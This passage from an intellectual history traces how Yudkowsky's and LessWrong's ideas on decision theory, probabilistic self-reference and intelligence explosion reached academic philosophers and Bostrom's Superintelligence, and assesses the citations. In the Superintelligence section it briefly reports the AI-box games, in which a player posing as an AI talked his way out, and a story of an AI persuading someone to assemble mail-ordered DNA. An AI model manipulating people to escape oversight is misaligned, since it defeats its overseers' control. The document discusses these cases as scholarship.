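Most AI researchers published nothing about the institute, but a few philosophers and logicians took up problems that Yudkowsky and the writers around him had posed online. The problems concerned probability, rational choice and formal logic, so a philosopher could work on them without a view on an intelligence explosion. Several of the texts and drafts have exact dates, which makes it easier to apply the four conditions for uncredited use.

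### Pascal's mugging

On a standard account, a rational agent maximizes expected utility. For each act, it multiplies the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adds up the results, then chooses the act with the highest total. In the seventeenth century, Blaise Pascal used similar reasoning to argue for belief in God, since an infinite reward outweighs any finite cost, however unlikely the reward is. Critics of his wager can blame the infinite reward, but *Pascal's Mugging* (Yudkowsky 2007) raises the same problem with finite stakes, which can be large enough to determine the choice even when their probability is tiny.

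In this Overcoming Bias post, a stranger demands five dollars and threatens otherwise to use "magic powers from outside the Matrix" to simulate and kill 3↑↑↑↑3 people. In this notation for very large numbers, 3↑3 is 3³, or 27; 3↑↑3 is 3²⁷, about 7.6 trillion; and 3↑↑↑3 is a tower of exponents 7.6 trillion threes high. The stranger's number has a fourth arrow and is larger still.

Yudkowsky asked how an AI would respond if it calculated probabilities by Solomonoff induction. This method gives each hypothesis a starting probability of about 2^−K, where K is the length in bits of the shortest program that generates it. But a short program can describe an enormous number. If one more arrow makes the program ten bits longer, the probability falls by a factor of about a thousand, while the number of victims rises from 7.6 trillion to a number with more digits than the universe has atoms. The expected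 loss from ignoring the threat therefore grows as the threat becomes more absurd, so the AI would pay.

Yudkowsky was sure that he would refuse, but he couldn't say which rule he was following. He considered penalizing hypotheses that need a lot of computation, but called this a hack. The penalty would also favour the theory that the galaxies are lights painted on a backdrop, which takes less computation than real galaxies. He had discussed a variant with Nick Hay, Peter de Blanc and Marcello Herreshoff in the summer of 2006 without finding a satisfactory answer, so he offered the problem to any analytic philosophers reading.

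In *Pascal's mugging*, Bostrom (2009) turned the thought experiment into a three-page dialogue for the philosophy journal *Analysis*. A mugger who has forgotten his gun asks Pascal for his wallet, which holds 10 livres, and promises to bring back much more the next day. Pascal puts the chance that the mugger is honest at 1 in 1,000, so the mugger offers 2,000 times the money. Pascal replies that he trusts the larger promise even less, because he doubts that the mugger has 20,000 livres.

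The mugger then claims magical powers. Pascal gives a probability of one in 10 quadrillion (10^−16) that the man has such powers and will use them to keep any promise, however generous. The 10 livres are worth one happy day to Pascal, so he would break even on a promise of 10 quadrillion extra happy days. The mugger offers 1,000 quadrillion (10^18). The expected gain is now 10^18 × 10^−16 = 100 days, or 99 after subtracting the day his 10 livres are worth, and Pascal hands over his wallet.

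Bostrom left out AI, program lengths and up-arrow notation. He also changed the threat into a reward. A 2010 LessWrong post, *Pascal's Mugging as an epistemic problem*, argues that an agent can escape the threat by committing in advance to ignore all blackmail, but that this doesn't help with Bostrom's version, because the mugger offers a trade.

Bostrom's version is easier to follow but weaker at one step. Pascal's reply about the 20,000 livres was good, and he could have used it again by giving larger magical promises lower probabilities, but he agrees to a single probability for all of them. The article omits Yudkowsky's earlier argument that the reply might fail even for an agent that becomes more doubtful as the promise grows, because under Solomonoff induction the probability shrinks much more slowly than the stakes can grow.

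In his only footnote, Bostrom says that "various people" had recently discussed related scenarios informally and that Yudkowsky named the problem in a post on Overcoming Bias, and he gives the post's web address. Three of the four conditions for uncredited use hold, since the post is public and dated, the article has the same kind of bargain with the same moral, and Bostrom clearly knew the post. The fourth fails because he cites it. "Various people" is fair, given the 2006 conversations, but Bostrom credits Yudkowsky only with the name, so a reader would not guess that the post also develops the problem itself in some detail.

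Later philosophers divided the credit in the same way. In Dylan Balfour's *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again* (2021), the mugger appeals to plausible facts about the long-term future instead of magic. Balfour credits Bostrom with the structure and "broad conceit" of the paper, and Yudkowsky with coining the term. He says the 2007 post appeared on LessWrong, which now has a copy but didn't exist until 2009. Jeffrey Sanford Russell's *Planning for Pascal's Mugging* (2022) continues Bostrom's story with a friend who advises Pascal to allow for mistakes in his own calculations. Its abstract cites only Bostrom, which is reasonable for a sequel to his dialogue but also shows how the journal article became the usual starting point.

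### Newcomb's problem and the timeless and updateless theories

The institute's circle wrote more about Newcomb's problem, another old puzzle in decision theory (the study of how a rational agent should choose). The philosopher Robert Nozick introduced the problem in 1969. You can take either an opaque box alone or both that box and a transparent one that contains $1,000. A predictor has already put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if it expected you to take only that box, and nothing if it expected you to take both.

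If the predictor is right 99% of the time, people who take one box average 0.99 × $1,000,000, or $990,000. People who take both get $1,000 for certain and find the million 1% of the time, so they average $11,000. In evidential decision theory, the rational choice is the act that would be the best news about the outcome, which is taking one box. In causal decision theory, it is the act with the best effects, which is taking both boxes, because your choice can't change what is already in them and taking both gives you $1,000 more either way.

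The evidential rule, too, can seem to give bad advice. Yudkowsky (2010), in *Timeless Decision Theory*, imagines that people with a certain gene tend to chew gum and to die of throat abscesses, although gum itself protects the throat. Among people with the gene, 89% of those who chew die, compared with 99% of those who don't. Among people without it, the figures are 8% and 11%. The evidential rule advises against chewing because chewing suggests that you have the gene, even though it lowers your risk of death either way. Yudkowsky wanted a theory that would recommend both chewing the gum and taking one box.

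Yudkowsky's solution was to treat a decision as the output of a computation. If the predictor works out your choice by modelling how you think, the same computation determines both what you do and what the predictor expects, so you should choose as if you were setting its output wherever it occurs. Whether you have the gene doesn't depend on that output, so you can chew the gum. By the same reasoning, two agents who know they think alike can cooperate in a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by betraying the other, but both do better if neither betrays than if both do. He said this made precise the "superrationality" described in the 1980s by Douglas Hofstadter, the cognitive scientist in whose laboratory Chalmers had studied.

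Yudkowsky's readers knew of his decision theory before he wrote it up. Wei Dai, a computer engineer who wrote on LessWrong, posted *Towards a New Decision Theory* on 13 August 2009 because he saw little hope that Yudkowsky would publish soon. A commenter asked how people could discuss a theory that existed only in unpublished material.

In his post, Dai imagines an AI that knows its own source code. The AI considers every program in which that code might be running, including any program that predicts it, and chooses the output that would make those programs turn out best. It doesn't discard possibilities when it gets new information, so LessWrong readers came to call the idea updateless decision theory.

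One of Dai's examples came from Vladimir Nesov, who had introduced it on LessWrong that March. A reliable predictor tosses a coin. If it lands heads, the predictor asks the AI for $100. If it lands tails, the predictor pays the AI $10,000, but only if the AI would have paid the $100 on heads. Suppose the AI starts with $100. An AI that would pay ends up with nothing on heads and $10,100 on tails, an average of $5,050. One that would refuse keeps $100 either way. Once the AI sees heads, paying only loses it $100, and an AI following either standard theory would refuse. An updateless AI pays because it follows the plan that looked best before the toss.

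The institute cared about such cases because of self-modification. *Updateless Decision Theory*, a page on LessWrong, explains that an AI whose later choices conflict with its earlier plans has a reason to rewrite itself, which is risky. Academic philosophers, who did not need this motive, had been arguing since the 1980s about agents who make plans and then have reason to abandon them.

### Meacham's rule

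Christopher Meacham published a rule very like Dai's in *Binding and Its Consequences* (*Philosophical Studies*, 2010). He was replying to a 2004 article by Frank Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne about agents who would do better if they could bind themselves to a plan.

In one of their cases, Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces and offers them to Eve one by one within two minutes. The first piece gives her half a unit of happiness, the next a quarter, and so on, for a total of one unit. If she takes infinitely many pieces, she will be expelled from Eden and lose ten units. Taking any given piece makes her slightly better off, whatever she does about the others. She therefore takes them all and ends up nine units worse off than if she had refused them all. If she could bind herself, she would commit to taking some finite number of pieces and stay in Eden.

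Arntzenius and his colleagues concluded that Eve's trouble comes from her inability to bind herself, not from a fault in decision theory. Meacham disagreed, arguing that an Eve who can bind herself has extra options and so faces a different problem, and that her success there doesn't excuse the theory's failure in the original one. He described a rule, which he called cohesive decision theory, as a counterexample to the view that an Eve who can't bind herself cannot do better.

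The rule looks at comprehensive strategies, each of which assigns an act to every decision problem an agent could face. It scores a strategy by

CoEU(CS) = Σ ic(wᵢ : CS) · iu(wᵢ).

Here CS is the strategy, and the wᵢ are the ways the world might turn out. ic is the probability the agent initially gives each one, supposing she follows the strategy, and iu is how much she initially values it. She then performs the act that the best strategy assigns to her present situation, which is in effect what she would have wanted to commit herself to in advance.

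Like Dai, Meacham judged plans from a starting point that later evidence doesn't change. In a follow-up post in February 2010, Dai came even closer to Meacham's formula by having the AI choose a complete mapping from observations to acts instead of one act at a time.

Meacham did not take the rule from Dai's post. His draft of 20 May 2009, written nearly three months before the post, already contains the formula under the name "committal decision theory". Dai had sent an early version of his idea to another mailing list in March 2006, according to *Timeline of decision theory*, a wiki page that Issa Rice started, so an earlier public text may exist, but there is no sign that Meacham had seen it. He thanks philosophers and the audiences of two academic meetings, and his references are to philosophers, including David Gauthier, Edward McClennen and Michael Bratman.

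The published version adds one idea to the May draft. In a long footnote, Meacham suggests extending the rule from one agent at different times to many agents, by choosing the best set of strategies for every possible agent. This also brings him closer to Dai, whose AI takes account of other programs that give the same output as itself. Meacham may have added the idea after Dai's post appeared, but the third condition still fails because nothing connects him with LessWrong. The extension is the obvious next step from his own rule, and Meacham presents it that way.

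There is also no sign that Dai took the idea from Meacham. Dai wrote that he was combining ideas from the forum with a few of his own, and his version depends on source code and the logical relations between programs, neither of which Meacham discusses. The two also disagreed about how much their rules had achieved. Under the evidential version of Meacham's rule, in a variant of Newcomb's problem where both boxes are transparent, you should take only one box even if you see that it is empty. Meacham listed this among the rule's "counterintuitive consequences" and allowed that standard decision theory might still be best, whereas Dai offered the same sort of behaviour as a solution.

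### Spohn's change of mind

The German philosopher Wolfgang Spohn had argued since 1976 for taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem. The usual defence of that choice is that the predictor rewards irrationality, so a rational person can't help being poorer. In *Reversing 30 years of discussion*, published in *Synthese*, Spohn (2012) wrote that this defence had come to sound "self-pitying" to him, and he now argued that causal decision theory itself recommends taking one box.

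He began with Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle of 1983. A scientist will pay you $10,000 if a brain scan at midnight shows that you intend to drink a toxin at noon the next day. The toxin would make you ill for a few hours, and you don't have to drink it to keep the money. But if you know you will have no reason to drink it at noon, it is hard to see how you could intend to at midnight.

Spohn answered by including the decision itself in the causal diagram. If you make up your mind before midnight and refuse to reconsider, your decision causes both the scan result and the drinking. Deciding to drink is then rational, because the money outweighs the illness. In Newcomb's problem, your decision can also be the common cause of the prediction and your act. When Spohn leaves the decision out of the diagram, the act seems to affect the earlier prediction, but the arrow between them is only a "shadow"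 of their hidden common cause.

Spohn himself pointed out the weakness in this account. People usually imagine deciding only after they hear about the boxes, which is too late to influence the predictor. He replied that a rational person may have been committed to taking one box all along without having thought about it, much as people believe there are no polar bears in Africa before anyone asks.

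Yudkowsky's theory, like Spohn's, adds something to the causal diagram that both the act and the prediction depend on, and so avoids the evidential theory's mistake about gum or smoking. Spohn adds a state of mind at a particular time, while Yudkowsky adds an abstract computation that can run in several places. The difference shows in a version of the problem, discussed in Meacham's draft, in which the predictor decides before you are born. The answers for Spohn's theory and the two online theories follow from their stated principles, assuming the predictor can model the agent.

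| Author | Earliest dated version | What connects the choice and the prediction | Choice if the prediction came before birth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spohn | Talk, April 2003 | An early decision causes both | Both boxes |
| Meacham, causal version | Draft, 20 May 2009 | The strategy's effects on the predictor | Both boxes |
| Meacham, evidential version | Draft, 20 May 2009 | The strategy is evidence of the prediction | One box |
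| Dai | Post, 13 August 2009 | The predictor's program depends on the agent's | One box |
| Yudkowsky | Institute report, 2010 | The same computation determines both | One box |

Spohn presented a first version of his paper in California in April 2003, seven years before Yudkowsky's report. The 2012 text may differ from the talk, but its references also suggest that Spohn did not draw on the institute's work. They include McClennen's 1990 book and several of Spohn's own works going back to 1976, and nothing from the institute. The same University of Michigan website hosts a preprint by Spohn and Meacham's draft. Both were probably papers for the Second Formal Epistemology Festival, whose participants Meacham thanks. The two philosophers therefore had an academic audience for these questions while LessWrong was discussing them separately.

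### Parallel discoveries with older sources

Neither philosopher's work meets the second or third condition for uncredited use. Their specific claims differ from Yudkowsky's, and neither shows any sign of having read him or Dai. Their papers are best described as parallel discoveries, helped by older work that several of these authors drew on.

McClennen is the clearest link. Meacham and Spohn both cite his 1990 book on planning, and Yudkowsky uses his 1985 paper about players who would gain by committing themselves in advance. Yudkowsky opens his own argument with an agent who could make an unbreakable resolution before the predictor acts. The agent would resolve to take one box, but would have no reason to resolve to avoid gum. Meacham started from a similar idea, and both could have got it from McClennen.

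Gauthier is relevant mainly to the updateless idea. In a 1994 article, "Assure and Threaten", he argued that a rational agent should assess whole plans of action, including promises and threats, and then carry out the best one. Meacham cites the article and explains that his own rule, unlike Gauthier's, doesn't require the agent to have made a plan earlier. *Timeline of decision theory* quotes a passage that places Dai's idea "in the wake of" Gauthier's and calls Meacham's procedure similar. That order is fair, but it doesn't show that Dai had read Gauthier.

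Others were looking for the same thing. According to the *Timeline*, in 2007 the philosopher Kenny Easwaran blogged about a protocol by Joshua Von Korff that takes one box in Newcomb's problem but smokes when smoking is merely a sign of a harmful gene. Gary Drescher's *Good and Real*, which the *Timeline* groups with the timeless and updateless theories, came out in 2006. The *Timeline* mentions Spohn only in a list of things still to add, so the online history of the subject was as incomplete as the academic references.

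### Armstrong on Sleeping Beauty

Stuart Armstrong's *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs* (2011) drew directly on the LessWrong posts. Armstrong worked with Bostrom at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. His paper deals with the Sleeping Beauty problem, in which experimenters put Beauty to sleep and toss a fair coin. If it lands heads, they wake her once. If it lands tails, they wake her twice and erase her memory of the first waking. Some philosophers argue that when she wakes, she should think the probability of heads is one half, and others argue for one third.

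Armstrong asked instead what Sleeping Beauty should do. Suppose that at each waking she can pay £x for a ticket worth £1 if the coin landed tails. If she buys, she ends up with two tickets on tails, because she makes the same choice at both wakings. If she wants to maximize her total gain, her expected gain is ½(−x) + ½ × 2(1 − x), which is positive when x is below two thirds. If she wants to maximize her average gain per waking, it is ½(−x) + ½(1 − x), which is positive when x is below one half. These two limits match the rival answers for the probability of tails, but here they differ because of what she wants.

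Armstrong, like Dai and Yudkowsky, has Beauty treat her choices at both wakings as connected. He calls beliefs in such connections "self-confirming linkings", because they are true if the agents hold them. A later revision of the paper describes his theory as "nothing but" the anthropic version of the "far more general" updateless decision theory.

Armstrong therefore gave generous credit for the idea, but the revision wrongly attributes functional decision theory, the institute's successor to the timeless theory, to Nate Soares and Benya Fallenstein. *Functional Decision Theory*, the 2017 paper that introduced it, is by Yudkowsky and Soares. Armstrong may have confused it with the institute's research agenda, *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, which Soares and Fallenstein wrote and which has a section on decision theory.

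Philosophers read the successor theory more closely than they had read Yudkowsky's 2010 report. Soares and the philosopher Ben Levinstein defended it in "Cheating Death in Damascus", which the *Journal of Philosophy* published in 2020. Others rejected it. Wolfgang Schwarz, in *On Functional Decision Theory*, a long blog post of 2018, argues that it is rational to take both boxes in the version of Newcomb's problem where they are transparent, even though people who irrationally take one usually end up richer. On his view, getting richer by behaving a certain way doesn't show that the behavior is rational. Spohn had grown tired of this reply, and the dispute still depends on whether it is sound.

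### A draft on truth and probability

The third idea began as an unpublished mathematical draft, "Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic", which Paul Christiano, Yudkowsky, Herreshoff and Mihaly Barasz put online in 2013. Yudkowsky had suggested in his Oxford chapter that an AI might prove that each change to its own code preserves its goals. Such an AI would have to reason about its own reasoning, and logicians had long known that this causes problems for formal systems.

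Alfred Tarski had identified the main obstacle in the 1930s. A consistent theory that can express ordinary arithmetic can refer to its own sentences by giving each one a code number, written ⌜φ⌝ for the sentence φ. Tarski proved that such a theory can't define a predicate True such that True(⌜φ⌝) holds exactly when φ does. If it could, it would contain a sentence equivalent to "this sentence is not true", which would be true if and only if it was not.

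Christiano and his co-authors replaced truth with probability. They wanted a function P that obeys the laws of probability, assigns probability 1 to every theorem of the theory, and appears as a symbol in the language, so that sentences can refer to their own probabilities. Ideally, the language would describe P exactly, so that if P(φ) = p, the sentence P(⌜φ⌝) = p would have probability 1.

This fails for a sentence G that is equivalent to "the probability of G is less than 1". If P(G) were below 1, the system would be certain of that, and so certain of G, which would make P(G) equal to 1. If P(G) were 1, the system would be certain of that, and so certain that G is false, which contradicts P(G) being 1.

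The draft avoids it by asking for slightly less. Its reflection principle says that for any rational numbers a and b,

if a < P(φ) < b, then P(a < P(⌜φ⌝) < b) = 1.

The system's beliefs about its own probabilities can be accurate to any degree of precision, but not exact. The first half of the argument about G still works, so P(G) = 1, but the second half fails. Since 1 lies between 0.999 and 1.001, the system assigns probability 1 to the claim that P(G) is above 0.999, and the same holds for any number of nines. It also assigns probability 1 to G, and therefore to the claim that P(G) is below 1. These beliefs are compatible. The belief that P(G) is below 1 is wrong, but the error is smaller than any amount the system could express.

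The proof that such a function exists uses a fixed-point theorem. It gives no way to calculate the function, which limits the function's use to a real AI. Also, if the theory treats probabilities as ordinary real numbers, the system assigns probability 1 to the claim that some whole number n exists for which the probability of G is below 1 − 1/n. Yet for each particular n, such as 10 or a million, it assigns probability 1 to the claim that the probability of G is above 1 − 1/n. Logicians call this ω-inconsistency, and many consider it a serious defect.

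### How logicians used the draft

Some philosophers and logicians were already working on probability and self-reference, so the draft offered them a new answer to a question they recognized. Hannes Leitgeb, a logician in Munich, had published "From Type-Free Truth to Type-Free Probability" in 2012, a year before the draft, so his basic approach did not come from it. In 2013 Michael Caie argued in the *Philosophical Review* that a rational person might have to break the laws of probability because of sentences about their own beliefs.

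Catrin Campbell-Moore, who wrote her doctorate in Leitgeb's group, cites the draft as an unpublished manuscript in her work on self-referential probability, published from 2015. She discusses its result that the laws of probability are consistent with an approximate form of self-knowledge, and mentions that its authors hoped such probabilities would be useful in AI. This is an engaged citation, because she explains the result and compares it with other approaches.

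Campbell-Moore's own solution, in a 2015 article in the *Review of Symbolic Logic*, allows some sentences to have only a range of probabilities, whereas the draft gives every sentence an exact probability and weakens the system's knowledge of it. She also restates the principle of self-knowledge using a truth predicate, which makes the principle consistent. Her method extends one that the philosopher Saul Kripke had used for truth in 1975, so she would not have needed the draft to find it. She used the draft as a rival answer and as evidence that the question mattered outside philosophy. The first and third conditions for uncredited use hold in her case, but the second fails for her own theory, and the fourth fails because she cites the draft.

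Leitgeb was more a predecessor of the draft than a user of it. He influenced the draft's academic readers through the research group he led, whose members were willing to take a proof seriously regardless of who had posted it.

### What made a text easy to take up

Campbell-Moore could use an unpublished draft because it had named authors, a fixed title and a theorem that a logician could check without trusting anything else the institute wrote. *Creating Friendly AI* contained no comparable proof. Readers could use its recommendations only if they accepted a particular picture of how people would build AI, and Chalmers objected to its maxims for this reason.

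Length and vocabulary probably mattered too. Yudkowsky stated Pascal's mugging in one sentence, and Bostrom could retell it for philosophers who had never heard of Solomonoff induction. The report on timeless decision theory is more than a hundred pages long. Dai's post is short, but he wrote it as a design for a program and left two large problems open: how the AI should handle uncertainty about mathematics, and how to translate human preferences into preferences about programs. Philosophers already had planning, commitment and causal diagrams to work with. Meacham and Spohn reached similar conclusions in terms their reviewers knew, and had no obvious reason to search a blog for others. In *Superintelligence*, even Bostrom, who knew the online work well, described the timeless and updateless theories as still under development.

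Personal contact also helped. Bostrom contributed to the discussions around Overcoming Bias, and Armstrong wrote on LessWrong while working at Oxford. Both could recognize a good problem online and knew how to present it to academics. Campbell-Moore seems to have used the draft without any such contact, though the mathematician John Baez had explained it to a wider audience on his blog in 2013.

These few cases all involve ideas that reached academic readers, so they can't show that a short, exact post would usually succeed. Most of the hundreds of posts in the Sequences were also short. Yudkowsky's 2007 appeal to analytic philosophers was unusual because he asked them to answer one precise question, and the philosopher who took it up had been citing him since 2002.

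## 2014: what Bostrom's Superintelligence cites and what it leaves out

Bostrom had been citing Yudkowsky for twelve years when Oxford University Press published his book *Superintelligence* (2014). In it, he describes several routes to a machine far more intelligent than any human, argues that a careless project could end in human extinction, and examines ways to keep such a machine safe. The book became a bestseller. Most of its readers had never seen the institute's documents, so they were likely to credit the ideas to whomever Bostrom credited.

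### Counting the bibliography

The bibliography runs from page 305 to page 324. Yudkowsky is the sole author of nine entries, and a tenth is a chapter on the ethics of AI that he wrote with Bostrom. Only Bostrom, with twenty, and Robin Hanson, with eleven, have more entries as sole author. Another eleven entries have at least one author from the institute's staff. In the table, "formal" means the work passed through an outside editor or reviewer.

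| Authors | Formal | Informal |
|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky alone | 2 | 7 |
| Yudkowsky and Bostrom | 1 | 0 |
| Shulman alone | 0 | 3 |
| Shulman with co-authors | 3 | 0 |
| Other institute staff | 3 | 2 |
| Total | 9 | 12 |

Yudkowsky's "Complex Value Systems are Required to Realize Valuable Futures" could go in either column, because Bostrom lists the 2011 institute report but not the version in conference proceedings, *Complex Value Systems in Friendly AI*. The table leaves out people more loosely associated with the institute, such as Paul Christiano and Bill Hibbard, who would add about six entries.

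The bibliography labels twelve entries as blogs. Six come from LessWrong or its wiki and two from Overcoming Bias. Yudkowsky wrote only one of the twelve, the December 2008 post "Sustained Strong Recursion". The other LessWrong entries are Wei Dai's post on decision theory, two items from Alexander Kruel's interviews, a comment by Holden Karnofsky, and a comment by a doctoral student about simulating a worm's nervous system. Bostrom cites comments under blog posts, so a rule against informal sources can't explain why he cites so few of Yudkowsky's posts.

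Yudkowsky appears in the notes to at least ten of the fifteen chapters. His 2008 Oxford chapter accounts for most of the citations, which appear in chapters 1, 3, 4, 6, 7 and 8. Bostrom engages with its ideas in several of these. In a box on page 98, he retells Yudkowsky's story of an AI that orders DNA by mail and persuades someone to assemble it. In chapter 7, he borrows Yudkowsky's example of magazine covers that show an insect and a woman in a torn dress. In a note on page 282, he credits Yudkowsky with the point that a safeguard may work in one setting and fail catastrophically in another. Bostrom also credits him with the term "seed AI", for an AI that begins modestly and improves itself (p. 266), and explains part of the design in *Creating Friendly AI* in a box on page 197.

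Bostrom's note on the AI-box experiments (p. 283) is less exact. He reports that the person playing the AI talked his way out in three of five games, and cites Yudkowsky's 2002 web page. But in an October 2008 blog post, Yudkowsky wrote that he had played three more games and never added them to that page. So the total of five seems to come from a post or conversation that the bibliography doesn't list. Bostrom also doesn't mention that Yudkowsky played the AI, and describes the player only as "an intelligent human".

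### Debts to people

In the acknowledgements, Bostrom writes that he tried to be "somewhat diligent" with citations but that "the influences are too many to fully document" (p. ix). He thanks sixty people for extensive discussions, among them Yudkowsky, Shulman and Anna Salamon. He also names eleven people who gave especially detailed comments, including Shulman and Luke Muehlhauser, then the institute's director. Two of the institute's staff, Malo Bourgon and Alex Vermeer, helped prepare the manuscript.

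These thanks are honest, but they don't show readers which ideas came from whom. Yudkowsky's name comes last of the sixty because the list is alphabetical, and nothing distinguishes his contribution from that of the chess champion Garry Kasparov, who is also listed.

Bostrom was more precise about Shulman. He credits Shulman with an idea in chapter 9 and a term in chapter 14, thanks him for help with a model of technology races, and says that several paragraphs on choosing embryos for intelligence draw heavily on their joint work (pp. 268, 283, 300, 302). Some of these acknowledgments are for things Shulman had said but not published, so Bostrom was able to credit what he heard in conversation when he remembered who had said it.

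### Coherent extrapolated volition in chapter 13

Bostrom credits Yudkowsky most fully in chapter 13, which asks what goal people should give a superintelligence if they don't trust their own moral opinions. On page 211 he introduces coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) as Yudkowsky's proposal and quotes its definition in full. Under CEV, the AI should carry out humanity's wish "if we knew more, thought faster", and met other conditions. Bostrom adds that Yudkowsky meant it as a sketch rather than a blueprint.

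Bostrom then explains the definition phrase by phrase. He says "thought faster" means being more intelligent and having thought things through, which is much more than speed. He takes Yudkowsky's requirement that the extrapolation converge to mean that the AI should act only on results it can predict with fair confidence. He also correctly reports that the AI would need less agreement to prevent an outcome than to steer the world towards one.

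Yudkowsky gave seven arguments for CEV. Bostrom (pp. 213–216) combines three of them into the argument that any explicit list of rules will have consequences nobody intended. The other four, which he discusses separately, are that CEV leaves room for moral growth, keeps the programmers from imposing their own values on everyone, gives people less reason to fight over who builds the AI, and leaves humanity in charge of its future.

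Bostrom uses his own example to illustrate the argument that CEV would give people less reason to fight. A member of the Afghan Taliban and a member of the Swedish Humanist Association would hardly agree on any particular future, but both might accept CEV, because each believes that people who knew more and thought more clearly would come to share their view. The example also shows a weakness in the argument, since at least one of them is wrong about where humanity's improved wishes would lead and would have reason to fight if they suspected it.

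Bostrom takes up questions that Yudkowsky had left largely open about whose wishes count, including whether to count those of embryos, the dead, animals and digital minds. One answer is to begin with the adults alive when the project starts and let their improved wishes decide whether to include anyone else (p. 216).

Bostrom also proposes alternatives to CEV. The simplest is an AI that does whatever is morally right, which would avoid having to decide how much agreement is enough. But the morally right act might be terrible for us. If pleasure is the only moral good, the AI might convert us and everything else into whatever matter produces the most of it. Bostrom therefore suggests a compromise in which the AI chooses among the morally permissible options according to CEV (pp. 218–220). This changes Yudkowsky's proposal substantially, because CEV places no outside moral limit on people's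 improved wishes.

In the notes, Bostrom suggests that CEV could make up for a faulty decision theory in the AI, because our improved selves would know about the fault and allow for it (p. 298). He also connects a proposal for a final human check on the AI's plans to the "last judge" in the CEV document (p. 299). Bostrom supplies the philosophical background that Yudkowsky had omitted. He points to ideal observer theories, which define what is right by what a fully informed and impartial judge would approve, and says that I. J. Good foreshadowed some of the same ideas in 1982 (pp. 262, 297).

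A philosopher who read only this chapter would know who proposed CEV, what he meant, which parts Bostrom had added, and where to find the original. Bostrom's citations have two small flaws. A later note wrongly places the CEV discussion in chapter 12 (p. 303). When Bostrom mentions Pascal's mugging among the unsolved problems of decision theory, he cites only his own article (p. 298), so a reader has to look it up to find Yudkowsky's name.

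### The debate behind chapter 4

In Chapter 4, Bostrom considers how quickly a machine could go from roughly human intelligence to superintelligence. Yudkowsky and Hanson had argued about this on Overcoming Bias in November and December 2008. Hanson, an economist, reasoned from the spread of farming and industry, which had each made the world economy grow much faster without letting one small group leave everybody else behind. He thought an AI would need many separate skills and pieces of knowledge. Because any one project would have to buy or copy most of them from others, he expected the whole field to advance more or less together.

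Yudkowsky thought that a single project could get far ahead in weeks or less. He argued that one discovery can make many others easier, and that a process that feeds on its own output can pass a threshold, as the Chicago reactor did. Above all, human inventors had never been able to redesign their own brains, while an AI could rewrite the abilities it used to improve itself. Hanson replied that Yudkowsky relied on concepts he had made up for the purpose, whereas economists had tested theirs against many past innovations. The complaint was fair, but if self-redesign really is new, there are no past cases to test it on.

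In 2013 Yudkowsky wrote up his side of the argument in the institute report *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*. Its central question is how much more intelligence an AI gains when it uses its intelligence to improve itself, which the report calls the returns on "cognitive reinvestment". He looked for evidence in the evolution of the human brain, the progress of chess programs and the history of computer chips, and asked researchers to build formal models that could be checked against all of this evidence.

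Bostrom draws on both men. On page 2 he uses Hanson's estimates that the world economy doubled every 224,000 years among hunter-gatherers, every 909 years under farming and every 6.3 years under industry. Another jump of similar size would make it double about every two weeks. He adds that his case doesn't depend on such extrapolations. The note for these figures leads to the wrong paper, one about betting markets (pp. 261, 313), so the errors in the book's notes are not limited to citations of the institute's work.

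### The rate of improvement

Bostrom's model, on page 65, is a single fraction:

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power ÷ recalcitrance, or dI/dt = O/R.

Optimization power is the design effort that goes into improving the system, weighted by the quality of that effort. Recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. Bostrom divides the effort into that of the system itself, the project that owns it and the rest of the world. "Crossover" is his term for the point at which the system contributes more than the other two combined.

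The fraction predicts nothing until someone says how its two parts change. Suppose the system is well past the crossover, so that the effort is roughly equal to its own intelligence, I. The result then depends on recalcitrance:

- If recalcitrance rises in proportion to intelligence, R = kI, then dI/dt = 1/k, and intelligence grows at a steady pace with no explosion.
- If recalcitrance is constant, R = k, then dI/dt = I/k, which is exponential growth.
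- If recalcitrance falls as intelligence rises, R = k/I, then dI/dt = I²/k, and intelligence becomes infinite within a finite time.

A box that starts on page 75 works through examples using Moore's law, the regular doubling of computing performance. If a team of constant size doubles a machine's intelligence every 18 months, each doubling takes the same effort but adds twice as much as the one before, so recalcitrance must be falling, as in the third case. If the machine then joins the work as the team's equal, and its effort grows with its intelligence, dI/dt = (1 + I) × I × (ln 2)/18, with time in months and I starting at 1. The solution reaches infinity after exactly 18 months, the time the team alone would have needed for one doubling. Physical limits would stop any real machine from doing this, but the example shows how much the speed of growth depends on who is doing the research.

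Yudkowsky had used the same mathematics in "Sustained Strong Recursion". He imagined Intel's engineers running on their own chips, so that every faster chip also made the engineers faster. If y is the logarithm of computing speed, a team working at a constant speed makes y rise steadily, but a team running on its own chips gives dy/dt = eʸ. If I = eʸ, this becomes dI/dt = I², which is Bostrom's third case with k set to 1. Bostrom correctly says in a note that the post discusses "a similar example" (p. 274), but he gives the source as LessWrong, which did not yet exist when the post was published in December 2008. It first appeared on Overcoming Bias as part of Yudkowsky's debate with Hanson, which the note does not mention.

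Bostrom uses "optimization power" for an input, whereas Yudkowsky, who had used the phrase in October 2008, measured it by results. In Yudkowsky's measure, you rank all possible outcomes and ask what fraction are at least as good as the one the system achieved. If the answer is one in 1,024, the system has shown ten bits of optimization power, because 1,024 is 2 to the tenth power. "Recalcitrance" appears to be Bostrom's own word, though the idea is close to the inverse of Yudkowsky's returns on reinvestment.

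The crossover also differs from the threshold in Yudkowsky's reactor comparison, where each improvement leads to at least one more. A machine may make most of its own improvements and still progress more and more slowly if each step is much harder than the last.

In the chapter's main text, Bostrom credits Yudkowsky by name with one idea: we think of the village idiot and Einstein as the two ends of the scale of intelligence, but on a scale of all possible minds they would be almost in the same place (p. 70). An AI that had improved only slightly might therefore seem to go from stupid to brilliant overnight. The note cites the exact page of Yudkowsky's chapter and adds *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* as "a more recent discussion" (p. 273).

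The chapter's notes don't mention the report again, though it is long and covers the same subject as the chapter. A later note lists attempts by Hanson, the economist Garett Jones and Salamon to study the intelligence explosion using the economics of growth, but none by Yudkowsky (p. 274). Bostrom may have written most of the chapter before the report came out in 2013, which would explain why the reference looks like a late addition, but not why he cites only one post from the 2008 debate.

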